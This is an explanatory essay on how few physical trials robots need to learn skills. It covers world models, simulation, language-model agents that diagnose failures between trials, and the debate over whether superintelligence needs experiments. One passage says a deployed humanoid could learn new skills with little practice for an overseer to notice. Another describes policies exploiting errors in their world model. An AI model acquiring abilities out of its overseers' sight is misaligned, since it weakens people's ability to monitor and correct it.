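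In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) improved the policy and the world model together. They began with a pretrained policy and 25 demonstrations for each of five types of task: stacking blocks, opening a book, wiping a whiteboard, scooping snacks and drawing a circle. Each round of training had four steps.

1. The robot makes 50 real trials of each type of task, and a person records whether each one succeeded.
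2. The world model trains on all of these trials, including the failures.
3. The policy makes 500 attempts at each type of task inside the world model, and a vision-language model picks out the successful ones.
4. The policy trains on the successful attempts, both real and imagined.

Training the world model on the robot's own trials, including its failures, made it much less likely to predict success wrongly. Guo and colleagues replayed 20 recorded failures in two versions of the model. The version trained only on successful demonstrations predicted success in 11 of them, while the version also trained on the robot's own trials predicted success in one.

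After two rounds, average success on the real robot rose from 46.0% to 86.8%. A policy trained on the same number of real trials without imagined attempts reached 75.2%, so adding the imagined attempts cut the failure rate by nearly half.

After one round, with 50 real trials and 500 imagined attempts per type of task, the policy reached 74.4%, about the same as the other policy after 100 real trials. The world model therefore roughly halved the number of real trials needed, and ten imagined attempts helped about as much as one real trial. This saving is useful, but far smaller than the thousandfold speed-ups of simulated walking.

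### When practice in the model makes the robot worse

Yin and colleagues found that when a policy trained for a long time inside a world model, it could keep improving there while its success rate on the real robot fell.

Training a policy in a model favours whatever actions the model scores highly, even when those scores are wrong. Suppose that a policy lifts a mug by the handle, which works 80% of the time in both the model and reality. Because the model's depth estimates are off by a few millimetres, it gives a grip on the rim a 95% chance of success, when the real chance is 40%. As training shifts the policy from the handle to the rim, its success rate rises to 95% in the model but falls to 40% in reality.

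Early in training, this effect is usually small because the policy still has faults, such as closing the gripper too soon, and correcting them raises both scores. Once those faults are fixed, more of the remaining gains come from errors in the model. Yin and colleagues saw the worst declines when a policy kept returning to a narrow set of situations that the model scored highly.

In several runs with less accurate world models, policies exploited the model by learning nonsensical movements that it rewarded, but these policies often still worked well on the real robot. Yin and colleagues suspect that the situations that triggered those movements never came up in reality.

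They recommend keeping the policy close to its pretrained version, or ending training when results on the real robot stop improving. Checking for this requires many physical trials throughout training. Yin and colleagues used 20 trials for each saved version of a policy. If the true success rate is 50%, the rate measured in 20 trials has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so a small decline could easily go unnoticed.

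A more accurate model would delay the problem, but Luo and colleagues warn that a model can predict better and still provide less useful practice. For example, it might become very accurate about the arm's movement through empty space but remain wrong about the moment of contact, which the grasp depends on.

### Which trials simulation removes

Simulation mainly replaces the early real-world trials, in which a robot moves at random, falls and searches at length for a first success. These trials are also the most likely to break something. For walking and similar skills, simulation can replace nearly all real-world practice. It can also replace some of the trials needed to compare policies. Across 18 policies, the success rates predicted by Yin and colleagues' world model correlated with the real ones at 0.88. That is accurate enough to discard weak policies, but probably not to choose between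 two strong ones.

Simulation only postpones the real-world trials that show how a particular object or machine behaves. An engineer can train a policy to insert a plug before the robot has touched the socket, but the robot must still try the socket to find out how tight it is. By then the policy is usually competent, so the trials are fewer and safer than they would have been before training.

As simulation gets faster, these postponed trials take up more of the total time. Suppose a skill needs five rounds of simulated training, each followed by 20 one-minute trials on the robot. The trials take 100 minutes in total, however fast the simulator is. They account for 3% of the time if each round of training takes ten hours, and 57% if it takes 15 minutes, in which case the whole process lasts just under three hours.

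A deployed humanoid with access to a good simulator of its own body might therefore learn a new way of running or climbing in an afternoon, with hardly any physical practice for an overseer to notice. It would still have to handle unfamiliar objects to learn to scoop, fold or insert them. *VLAW* used 100 real trials for each type of task, after people had provided demonstrations.

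## Reasoning between trials

A learner gains more from the real trials that remain after simulation if it can work out why each one failed. Luo and colleagues list several possible causes for the arm that keeps missing its grasp. Its policy may never produce the right recovery movement, its model of contact may classify a light touch as a firm hold, or it may have recovered from the same failure before without storing what worked. Each cause needs a different repair. An arm that tries repairs one after another uses a trial on every wrong guess, while a good diagnosis could lead to the right repair at once. Language models can now attempt this diagnosis from camera images and logs, and several experiments in 2026 tested how many trials this saves.

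### A rough simulator and five real trials

In *SimEX*, Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026) at Amazon and two American universities gave a coding agent five real trials per task and no demonstrations. They had the agent improve a toolbox made up of a library of robot functions and a written guide to their limits and known failures. At the start, the robot's software could read the cameras, move the arms to a chosen position and work the grippers, but it had no skills such as picking up a plate. For each attempt, a language model reads the toolbox and the task, then writes a program that runs without further help from the model.

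The agent first builds a simulation from a photograph of the workspace, a description of the objects and a collection of 3D shapes. The simulation only has to be roughly accurate. The simulated towel, for example, was a crude approximation of cloth.

The agent then practises in this simulation without knowing which tasks the researchers will test. It invents 24 to 32 varied tasks, writes a success check for each, and looks for a weakness that several failures share. It works on that weakness in the next round, while repeating some solved tasks so that a repair doesn't break an old skill. Four copies of the agent do this in parallel for 20 rounds each. They can read short descriptions of one another's experiments but cannot copy the code.

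Each of the five real trials then goes through the following steps.

1. The robot attempts the task once, and the software records the camera images and the program's log.
2. The agent runs the same program in the simulator. If the simulated attempt doesn't fail in the way the real one did, the agent corrects the simulator and runs the program again.
3. The agent writes down possible explanations for the failure and builds four different repairs.
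4. The simulator tests the old toolbox and the four repaired ones on the failed attempt and on five new scenes, which makes about 30 simulated attempts for one real trial.
5. The agent studies the results, decides how far to trust each of them, and chooses a toolbox for the next real trial.

After five trials, the two-armed robot put four plates into a tote in 10 of 10 tests, folded a towel in half in 8 of 10, and scanned and packed two objects in 8 of 10. It succeeded in 26 of 30 tests overall, while none of the four alternative methods succeeded in more than 3. The trials took about ten minutes of robot time per task, and a person reset the scene between them.

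The best alternative was a version of ENPIRE restricted to the same five trials. ENPIRE, in which coding agents run experiments on the robot, was designed for hours of practice, so the score is weak evidence of how well it works under those conditions. But the score shows that an agent achieves very little with five physical trials if it has nowhere else to experiment.

### Hours of thinking for minutes of robot time

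On the barcode tasks, each copy of the agent spent an average of 5.4 hours thinking during simulated practice, and the agent spent another 31 minutes thinking during the five-trial stage. These figures include only the model's response time, not the simulator's running time.

The method greatly reduces N in the time formula but also reduces u, so it cuts the number of trials far more than it cuts the total time. If the four copies run side by side, a first task takes at least 324 minutes of thinking before the trials, 31 minutes between them and 10 minutes on the robot. That is about six hours, with robot utilisation of about 3%. A robot that practised for the whole six hours could run about 180 two-minute trials. *ConRFT* used fewer, roughly a hundred per task, though it started from a pretrained robot model and human demonstrations.

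A second task of the same kind would be much quicker, because the toolbox from the simulated practice isn't specific to one task. It would take only the 31 minutes of thinking and 10 minutes of trials.

Thinking time is also easier to reduce than robot time. If the model responded ten times faster, the first task would take about 46 minutes, again leaving out the simulator's running time. The trials on the robot would still take ten minutes, more than a fifth of the total.

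### Do stronger models need fewer trials?

Hu and colleagues repeated the seven barcode tasks with four language models. Because so many runs were impractical on hardware, they replaced the real robot with a second simulator that had different physics. The agents could not inspect this simulator's code or the true positions of objects. Each percentage below comes from 35 separate runs with five tests each.

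| Method | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad simulated practice, no trials | 1% | 2% | 4% | 0% |
| Five trials, no simulation | 0% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Narrow simulated practice, then five trials with simulated tests of repairs | 24% | 18% | 13% | 11% |
| Broad simulated practice, then five trials without simulated tests of repairs | 58% | 62% | 55% | 55% |
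| Full method | 85% | 77% | 67% | 82% |

When the models could test repairs in simulation, replacing GPT-5.5 with the stronger GPT-6 Astra raised success from 67% to 82% with the same five trials. Without simulated tests, both models reached 55%, so Astra showed no overall advantage at choosing repairs directly from the recordings of a failed trial. These results are evidence that a more capable model can get more from a fixed number of trials, provided that it can test its ideas before using another trial.

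The result is less certain than it looks from the two averages. Astra had 27 more successes than GPT-5.5 across 175 tests, but 12 of them came from a single task, scanning a bottle and a block, and GPT-5.5 did better on the task with two bottles. Each model also did all the work in its own runs, from the simulated practice to the final programs, so the 15-point gain may not come entirely from reasoning between trials. Every run had five trials, so the comparison doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 could have reached 82% with more trials, or how many more it would have needed.

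The table also shows how much success depended on preparation. With Fable 5.1, narrowing the simulated practice lowered success by 61 percentage points, and removing the simulated tests of repairs lowered it by 27. Real trials were still essential on the barcode tasks, where the toolbox almost never worked in the second simulator at first but improved sharply after one trial and one repair. On an easier task, moving one plate into a tote that had shifted slightly, simulated practice alone led to 25 successes in 25 tests.

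In *Where is Physical RSI capability from?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the number of attempts more directly. Their test, PhysRSI-eval, gives a language model 18 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, such as stacking blocks, pouring and plugging in a charger. The model makes one attempt per round, receives a score and a reason for any failure, and revises its notes and programs before the next round, while its weights stay fixed. It stops at its first success or after 17 rounds.

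The test has five measures, each with a maximum of 1. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, differ greatly on them.

| Measure | What it captures | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-attempt performance | Average score before any practice, with partial credit | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Efficiency | How early the gains came | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Success | Average score from the round when the model first came close to its peak | 0.85 | 0.47 |
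| Budget | Share of the allowed robot movement left unused, on solved tasks | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Improvement | Share of tasks failed in the first round but solved later | 0.75 | 0.39 |

Astra solved 15 tasks, including all seven that Sol solved. On those seven, Sol needed 68 rounds in total and Astra needed 15. This is the clearest evidence that a better model can reduce N, here by a factor of about 4.5. Some of the reduction comes from better first attempts rather than faster learning, since Astra solved four of the seven in the first round. Each model also had only one run per task, so a single success may be luck.

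Success depends on more than programming skill. GPT-5.6 Sol outscored Astra on two public coding tests but solved only one of the 18 tasks. Across six models, first-attempt performance correlated most strongly with scores on spatial tests, and recovery from failure correlated most strongly with scores on visual perception tests. Coding scores had the weakest correlation with every measure. With only six models, these patterns could easily be chance. None of the six managed to insert a key, store tools in a toolbox or swap blocks within 17 rounds.

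### What a model needs to learn from a failure

Li and colleagues also tested whether GPT-6 Astra was learning from its attempts or just benefiting from having several. They ran each of six tasks twice for six rounds, changed the layout every round and counted successes in the last three rounds. Astra succeeded in 15 of 36 attempts when it had everything from earlier rounds and in 3 of 36 when they withheld it, so repeated attempts alone explain little of the improvement.

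Most of the benefit came from feedback on each attempt. Astra succeeded in only 5 of 36 attempts when it had its notes, images and movement records but not the scores or reasons for failure. With just its notes and that feedback, it succeeded in 17 of 36.

The simulator has the exact position of every object and can report why an attempt failed. A robot working alone lacks this information, which is a serious limitation. The automatic detectors in *FailBench* did little better than guessing on contact-heavy assembly. A strong reasoner with a poor success check could lose much of its advantage, because it would be explaining failures it had misidentified.

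What the model learned was partly reusable. Astra's saved notes and programs, without further revision, led to success in 25 of 60 attempts on new layouts. In three examples with Claude models, files from other tasks also led to an earlier first success, in one case in round one instead of round nine.

### Adapting within four attempts

A robot can also learn from its last few attempts without stopping to reason in words. *VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) added a memory to a pretrained vision-language-action model. The memory holds what the robot saw and did in earlier attempts and whether they succeeded. A small added network uses it to adjust the signals that guide the robot's movements. All the weights stay fixed during use, so this is a form of in-context learning.

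The researchers train the added network on histories in which performance improves, so that it learns how behaviour should change with experience. One source is a recording of an ordinary reinforcement learning run in simulation. Another is a sequence of robot attempts, the first unaided, followed by attempts in which a person controls the first third, then the first two thirds, and finally the whole movement.

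On a real arm that put fruit into a bowl or onto a plate, average success rose from 42% on the first attempt to 62% on the fourth, over 45 runs. The original model, without the memory, succeeded 47% of the time, so the robot with memory did slightly worse than the original at first but better by the second attempt. The gains were clearest for apples and starfruit, which the gripper had to hold in the right place. Success with small, soft grapes went up and down, probably because almost any grip worked. The robot also improved over successive attempts at putting a red pepper into a metal pot, though neither object was in its training data.

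Four attempts are very few, but the robot was adjusting a skill it already had, and it started with about 80 demonstrations and 60 episodes with varying amounts of human control. In simulation, the method raised the average success rate by 17.6 percentage points on six tasks from its training data and by 7.3 points on six new ones.

So few trials can be enough when a robot already has the necessary skills and only has to learn which one to use. In another of the experiments, the robot had to put a power adapter on either a green or a yellow plate, and only the reward revealed which was correct. It could already do both, so one result identified the right plate, and its success rate rose after the first attempt.

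### What general models can do with little practice

Some general models now need hardly any practice on certain tasks. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in 61 of 100 new episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor.

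Grasping was much harder. In 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher, the nine models got only five dishes into place, and no attempt at the laundry task ended with anything in the machine. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that whenever a model succeeded in moving a box to a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms instead of closing its fingers around it. In a separate test, seven models broke a dish at least once, although the instructions described it as fragile.

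All nine models walked the robot to its goal without moving a package, but a separate controller kept it balanced. In Anthropic's tests, language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves and did better when they supervised a pretrained controller. A general model's low N on such a task therefore depends partly on the practice used to train the controller.

Long jobs remain difficult too. In November 2026, nine models controlling a simulated two-armed robot completed none of 16 full work routines, according to Kiến Thức's Vietnamese news article *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, completed 46 of 80 short tasks from prepared starting positions. It completed five of the 16 routines when it controlled free-floating grippers instead of a robot body, so the body's limits probably account for some of the difficulty.

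### Waiting for the model to respond

A model that controls the robot live has to respond before each new movement. Hu and colleagues tried this on three barcode tasks with the same model that had written programs for the robot. In a typical attempt, the robot spent 40 minutes waiting for about 30 responses, over 50 times as long as it spent moving. None of the 15 attempts finished within the time limit. Writing a program in advance took about 30 seconds per task, and all three programs worked when the researchers checked them.

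Live control can still be worth the extra time if trials are more limited than time. In *SEAR*, live control scored about twice as high as programs written in advance, probably because the model could detect and correct mistakes during the attempt.

The software between the model and the robot causes some of the delay. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which OpenAI's Astra model used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in five of ten attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. New controls let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. It then succeeded in all ten attempts, with a median of four minutes. The average cost of running the model fell from $164.34 to $12.72 per attempt.

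Simulated tests can hide the delay that reasoning causes. PhysRSI-eval allows up to 70 minutes of reasoning during an attempt that contains at most 52 seconds of robot movement. The movement limit counts only the robot's control steps, so a model can reason between commands without using up its movement time. On a real conveyor, an object would move out of reach while the model was reasoning.

Researchers interviewed in Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* disagree about whether large models will eventually control robots directly. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks one model could both reason and move well, while Zeyu Shen of Princeton thinks Astra is too slow to react to sudden changes. A coding agent can avoid much of this problem by writing or training a fast controller between trials, as ENPIRE's agents did. The model's response time still slows learning,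 but the finished skill runs at the controller's speed.

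## The argument that intelligence makes experiments unnecessary

The coding agent in *SimEX* needed only five real trials per task after hours of thinking and simulated practice. Some writers on AI risk expect a far more intelligent system to need almost none. Their argument has four steps.

1. Existing observations contain far more information than people have extracted from them.
2. A better reasoner can extract it.
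3. Such a reasoner can also make the remaining tests fewer or faster, or run them in parallel.
4. The need for physical trials therefore limits it only weakly.

The first two steps come from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with a commentary. The third comes from *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

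The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects this argument in *Thinkism*, an essay on the blog The Technium. Kelly says that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

### How much information observations contain

In Yudkowsky's story, stars across the galaxy start to flicker, sending about one bit of information a second. In seven weeks, humanity receives 4,194,304 bits, or about half a megabyte, the size of a small photo. The people in the story are much cleverer on average than real people. After years of analysis, many of them conclude that the bits form a picture of a world with five dimensions of space. Two more pictures, each ten years after the last, are enough for them to work out most of how objects in that world move.

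Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in the available data. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

The pseudonymous physicist titotal disputes this claim. Under Newton's law, two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. A gentle breeze pushes on each apple with about 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times as much. A webcam video would show the apples falling side by side, with no visible sign that they attract each other. The video would fit simpler explanations equally well, such as the ground pulling on everything or the camera being in an accelerating spaceship. More frames would add little, because the 21st mostly repeats the first 20. To measure this attraction in a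 laboratory, Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment, including a 160-kilogram ball and a cage to keep out the wind.

Yudkowsky's claim is weaker than it first sounds, because a reasoner can consider a hypothesis without having good evidence for it. He also accepts that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. The two writers therefore agree on this principle but disagree about how much one can learn from an apple.

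There is good evidence for the first step elsewhere in science. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, notes in *Machines of Loving Grace* that biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. The online supplement uses Einstein as its example. General relativity explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit, so physicists already had strong evidence for the theory before the solar eclipse of 1919 provided a new test. But they could do without a new experiment because astronomers had already spent centuries making the observations that revealed the oddity.

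Sometimes nobody has collected the data needed to answer a question. Amodei points out that particle physicists have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by building a bigger accelerator sooner. A robot is in a similar position. Existing recordings contain a lot about how mugs, doors and towels usually behave, but probably nothing about how loose the elbow joint of one particular arm is.

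### What a reasoner can work out in practice

Even if the data contain an answer, finding it may take too much computation. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives the example of finding the shortest route through a list of cities. The answer follows from the map alone, but trying every route through a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

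The time needed to try every option is a poor guide to what a clever reasoner can do. In 2006, mathematicians finished proving which route through 85,900 points was the shortest by ruling out nearly all the routes without trying them. Some problems of this kind may still be out of reach.

The computer scientist mainly argues that people and machines reason with concepts they have already stored, and that acquiring those concepts takes a lot of data and processing. A mind that started with no knowledge would therefore learn slowly at first, however well it was designed. One reader replied that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, can start from the rules of a game and reach superhuman strength in an afternoon. But AlphaZero did this by playing millions of games against itself, which was quick because the rules of chess or Go are enough to simulate the game perfectly, whereas nobody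 has equally exact rules for how cloth moves.

This objection matters less for a deployed system, whose developer has already done the pretraining. The need for pretraining limits how quickly a company can build a capable reasoner more than how quickly the finished reasoner can learn to use an arm. The robot tests also support the second step to some extent. In PhysRSI-eval, GPT-6 Astra needed far fewer rounds than GPT-6 Sol, but it did much worse without accurate feedback on its attempts.

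### Replacing slow tests with faster ones

The online supplement accepts that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results. It compares them to someone whose shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast, as Amdahl's law predicts. The supplement then lists ways to shorten the wait, all of which have a counterpart in robot learning.

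| Way to avoid a slow test | Counterpart in robot learning | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Find the answer in old observations | Pretrained robot models | Recordings of similar situations |
| Find a faster test that is just as reliable | Trials that start with the pin just above its hole | How fast the robot can move |
| Run many rough tests in parallel | Thousands of simulated robots | The simulation gap |
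| Learn several things from one complicated test | Movements that reveal an arm's load and friction together | What the sensors record |
| Build devices that run tests faster | Stations that reset and score themselves | Time and parts to build them |
| Build something that works whichever guess is right | Training across a wide range of friction and mass | Whether the range includes the true values |

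The third step is plausible for robots because engineers already use all of these methods. How much time they save is harder to predict. The supplement cites the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under budget, a modest saving on a plan of 15 years and $3 billion. But the project mapped most of the genome in its last two years, with improved methods and equipment, so work on the tools eventually made the research much faster.

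Space probes are another of the supplement's examples. Because experiments in space are expensive, engineers spend a long time getting the design right and give the probe general instruments that they can redirect from Earth. But they also test its parts on the ground, so careful thought moves many of the trials to where they are cheaper without eliminating them. Thane Ruthenis makes a similar point about rockets in *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*. Engineers could learn enough from small experiments to build a full-size rocket that works the first time, but Ruthenis says this usually costs more than building prototypes.

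Amodei's main objection is that processes in the outside world run at their own speed. Cells grow at a fixed rate, and scientists often have to finish one experiment before designing the next. He expects these limits to be severe at first and to weaken as AI systems invent better tools and work on many discoveries at once.

Kelly and Amodei take most of their examples from biology, where each test is slow, but a robot's trials are much shorter. Done one after another, 20 one-minute grasps take 20 minutes, while 20 week-long cell cultures take nearly five months. Having to work in sequence therefore limits learning to grasp much less than it limits curing a disease.

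Timothy B. Lee argues in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* that engineers need real-world data before they can build a realistic simulator. A rocket designer might leave out of a simulation the way fuel sloshes in the tank, and the simulated rocket would fly perfectly. If the designer knew about the sloshing, they could allow for it in the real rocket from the start.

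Lee's main example is Waymo, which by 2021 had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. Lee wrote that the simulated practice did not seem to have produced superhuman driving. That judgement is now out of date, at least for safety, because Waymo's cars have a low rate of injury crashes. But Waymo achieved that rate with hundreds of millions of miles of real driving, so its success is not evidence that simulation alone would have been enough.

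Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue more generally in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many limits on an AI system lie outside it, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. Narayanan adds in his slides that AI can't get much further by learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so the pace of adoption limits progress. For a fleet of robots already at work, much of that adoption has happened, and the robots can practise as they work.

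### A perfect physicist with an unfamiliar arm

A thought experiment can separate what can be learned by reasoning from what can be learned only through contact with the world. In it, a physicist who knows every law of mechanics and calculates instantly takes control of an unfamiliar robot arm holding a sealed box. Nobody knows the weight of the box or the amount of friction and slack in the arm's elbow.

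Thinking harder will not reveal these values. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* gives the example of someone with three siblings. If we know only that the first is male and the second female, no intelligence can deduce the sex of the third. The physicist can narrow the possibilities a little, because similar gearboxes usually have friction within a certain range. But many combinations of weight, friction and slack would still fit everything the physicist has seen.

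A few movements can settle the matter. To keep the example simple, suppose that only the elbow moves, that the physicist has already subtracted the arm's own weight, and that the box behaves like a single point of mass. The torque, or turning force, that the elbow's motor must supply is

τ = m l² α + m g l cos θ ± F

where

- m is the mass of the box and l its distance from the elbow;
- α is how fast the rotation speeds up;
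- g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s²;
- θ is the angle of the forearm above the horizontal;
- F is the friction, with a plus sign when the arm rises and a minus sign when it falls.

First, the physicist slowly raises the forearm through the horizontal, which takes 7.1 newton-metres of torque, and then slowly lowers it, which takes 4.7. The average, 5.9, is the torque needed against gravity, and half the difference, 1.2, is the friction.

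This does not reveal the mass, because a 2-kilogram box 30 centimetres from the elbow needs the same torque against gravity as a 1-kilogram box at 60 centimetres. So the physicist accelerates the rotation at 5 radians per second squared. This takes an extra 0.9 newton-metres if the box is heavy and close, and 1.8 if it is light and far away.

Finally, the physicist reverses the motor while watching the hand through a camera. If the motor turns by half a degree before the hand moves, the joint has half a degree of slack. With the hand 80 centimetres from the joint, that slack shifts it by 7 millimetres, more than the width of the holes in ENPIRE's pin-insertion task.

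The whole test could take less than a minute. Finding the same four values (mass, distance, friction and slack) to within 1% of their possible ranges requires about 27 bits, so a learner that gets only pass-or-fail results would need at least 27 trials. The physicist needs fewer because the sensors measure quantities and each movement distinguishes between particular explanations.

Engineers already do something similar, called system identification. In *The Dynamic Model of the UR10 Robot and its ROS2 Integration* (2025), a robot arm repeats planned movements with and without its load so that engineers can calculate the load's mass, balance point and resistance to rotation. *System Identification For Constrained Robots* (2024) describes using a computer to choose a humanoid robot's test movements in advance, so that each unknown value would affect the measurements in a clearly different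 way.

A reader's comment on Ruthenis's essay reaches the same conclusion about an unfamiliar pinball table. No intelligence could play it expertly from a photograph, because the photograph does not show every surface bump or worn bumper. But a player who could analyse the ball's path precisely would not need thousands of games. Rolling the ball across the table from several directions might be enough. Ruthenis replied that sensors could collect the same information without any games, but this would still require measuring the table.

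The physicist's test also has limits. Friction can behave differently at different speeds, so slow movements may reveal little about fast ones. *Probabilistic Latent Variable Modeling for Dynamic Friction Identification and Estimation* (2024) notes that engineers may also have assumed the wrong kind of friction model, which is hard to detect. If the box contains a liquid, the equation above is wrong, and the physicist will discover this only by moving the box so that the liquid sloshes.

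### Knowing an arm and moving it well

A robot has little need to discover laws of physics, because the laws that govern mugs and gearboxes are in textbooks that were probably in its pretrained model's training data. The falling apple example is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a robot could learn a physical skill. The robot does have to measure properties of its own body and surroundings, which requires physical contact but often only a few well-chosen movements. It must then learn to use that knowledge to move quickly and accurately as the situation changes.

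Ruthenis argues that practice helps only because it reveals how an environment works. Someone who has just learned the rules of noughts and crosses can see that the centre square is a good first move without playing a game. By the same logic, a robot with an exact model of its arm and the mug could calculate how to lift it. Ruthenis concedes that practice is often the most efficient way to learn how an environment works, and that conscious reasoning is too slow to coordinate muscles in a brawl.

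Training a fast policy in simulation partly avoids the speed problem, and needs no physical trials if the simulation is good enough. Simulation is often good enough for walking but often not for fitting a pin into a hole, so the robot has to practise on the real hole even though the physical laws involved are known.

An older experiment shows that better measurements do not automatically lead to better control. In *System Identification and Control of Valkyrie through SVA--Based Regressor Computation* (2016), a four-jointed arm moved back and forth while a computer estimated its physical properties. When the controller started using these estimates after about 35 seconds, the joints' average error moved closer to zero, but the error still varied around that average about as much as before.

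Fluent control also has an advantage over pure prediction because a robot can correct its movements as it goes. Amodei notes that even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, only slightly further ahead than people can today. But a robot that checks a rolling ball's position ten times a second has to predict only a fraction of a second ahead. Throwing is harder in this respect because the robot can't correct the ball's path after letting go. Skills that allow correction therefore don't require such exact knowledge, and probably take fewer trials to learn.

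### Human learners as proof that few trials can be enough

*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, argues partly that machines should be able to learn many skills with little practice because people can. It discusses what would happen if AI systems took over AI research and rapidly improved their own software. Forethought expects such systems to invent learning algorithms that need no more data than people do, and possibly less.

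One objection is that a learning algorithm developed on computer tasks might fail in the physical world. Forethought answers that learning algorithms transfer to new tasks better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the algorithm that trained it can learn both games. Similarly, human learning evolved for life on the savanna, but people now use it to study string theory. AI companies would also have an advantage over evolution, because they could test each new algorithm on very different tasks, including some physical ones, and keep the algorithms that transferred best.

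Robot experiments support this distinction. In *DayDreamer*, one learning method worked for both walking and sorting objects, though sorting took much longer to learn. An algorithm that works on a new task may still need many trials, as AlphaZero did for each game. Forethought's conclusion therefore depends on future algorithms also being sample-efficient. Forethought is unsure whether training from scratch will reach human efficiency and puts more hope in better in-context learning, synthetic data or a new approach. According to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor's website, in-context learning is already sample-efficient, but only for a limited set of tasks.

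Human learning is also a complicated benchmark. A teenager can usually learn to drive in under 100 hours, but only after more than 80,000 waking hours of seeing, moving and judging distances, so a fair comparison would be with a pretrained robot. Toddlers take thousands of steps and fall many times before they walk well, while the four-legged robot in *A Walk in the Park* learned to walk in 20 minutes. Some skills, such as playing the violin, take people years.

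Even so, a robot that learned as efficiently as a person would learn fast. Suppose a skill takes a person 100 hours of practice, which is more than three months at an hour a day. A robot that learned as much from each hour and practised 90% of the time would finish in 4.6 days, and other robots could then copy the skill. This example supports the fourth step of the argument better than the falling apple does, because people already have the learning ability it assumes. But it also assumes that someone has solved the problems of resets, success checks and wear.

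In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that sample efficiency cannot help if the relevant data do not exist. There is plenty of text about knife fights, for example, but no large record of the movements that win them. Reed also doubts that AI researchers confined to a data centre could recognise a better learning algorithm without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Forethought's plan to test algorithms on physical tasks partly answers this doubt, but it still requires some contact with the world.

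Reed's argument is strongest for an isolated system. A deployed robot can create the missing data by practising, and Reed expects AI systems to acquire most new abilities through such contact with the world. If Reed is right, the most capable learners will be systems already deployed, which would make learning after deployment more important.

### Three hundred years of experience in four months

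Forethought estimates that AI companies could gather the data for most jobs quickly. For each job, 1,000 people would record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, producing 300 years' worth of experience (1,000 times four months is 333 years).

These are working years, so with a 40-hour week, each person would record about 690 hours, for a total of 690,000 hours or 79 years of continuous video. An event that a worker meets once every ten years would still appear about 33 times. But the recordings would all come from the same four months, so summer recordings would not show anyone clearing snow. They would also not follow any one person from beginner to expert.

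A screen recording captures much of what an office worker does, but a camera misses some of the most important parts of a physical skill. It shows a hand turning a key but not how hard the fingers press or how the lock resists. A robot's hand also differs from a person's in shape and strength, so it can't simply copy the movement. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* shows that a single demonstration can be enough for many everyday tasks. In harder cases, such as whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, imitation alone has been a poor substitute for practice, even though the demonstrations included the robot's own movements, which a head camera would not record.

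Watching video can still save a robot a lot of practice, because it shows the robot what to attempt. If recordings raise its success rate from almost nothing to 40 or 50%, the robot no longer has to search for a first success. Three hundred years of video might therefore replace most of the early trials for a common skill. The robot would still have to practise to learn the forces involved and the details of its own body.

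### Estimating difficulty one skill at a time

Kelly could be right that thinking alone is not enough even if Yudkowsky is right that the delay is short. Physical trials could take up nearly all of the time a brilliant learner needs and still be over in an afternoon. Similarly, in the shopping example, the hour in the store is a third of the trip by horse and five sixths of the trip by car, even though the trip by car is shorter.

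*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, proposes making such disagreements more concrete by choosing one technology, defining it precisely, stating assumptions about the AI systems and their equipment, and then estimating how long the work would take. Epoch AI complains that people have thought hard about how capable AI systems will become, but rarely about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It knows of only one public example that follows all these steps, a study of solar power by Damon Binder.

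Epoch AI defends the approach with past successes. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Epoch AI admits that it chose its examples because they succeeded. The examples are also better evidence that engineers can show that something is possible than that they can predict when it will happen.

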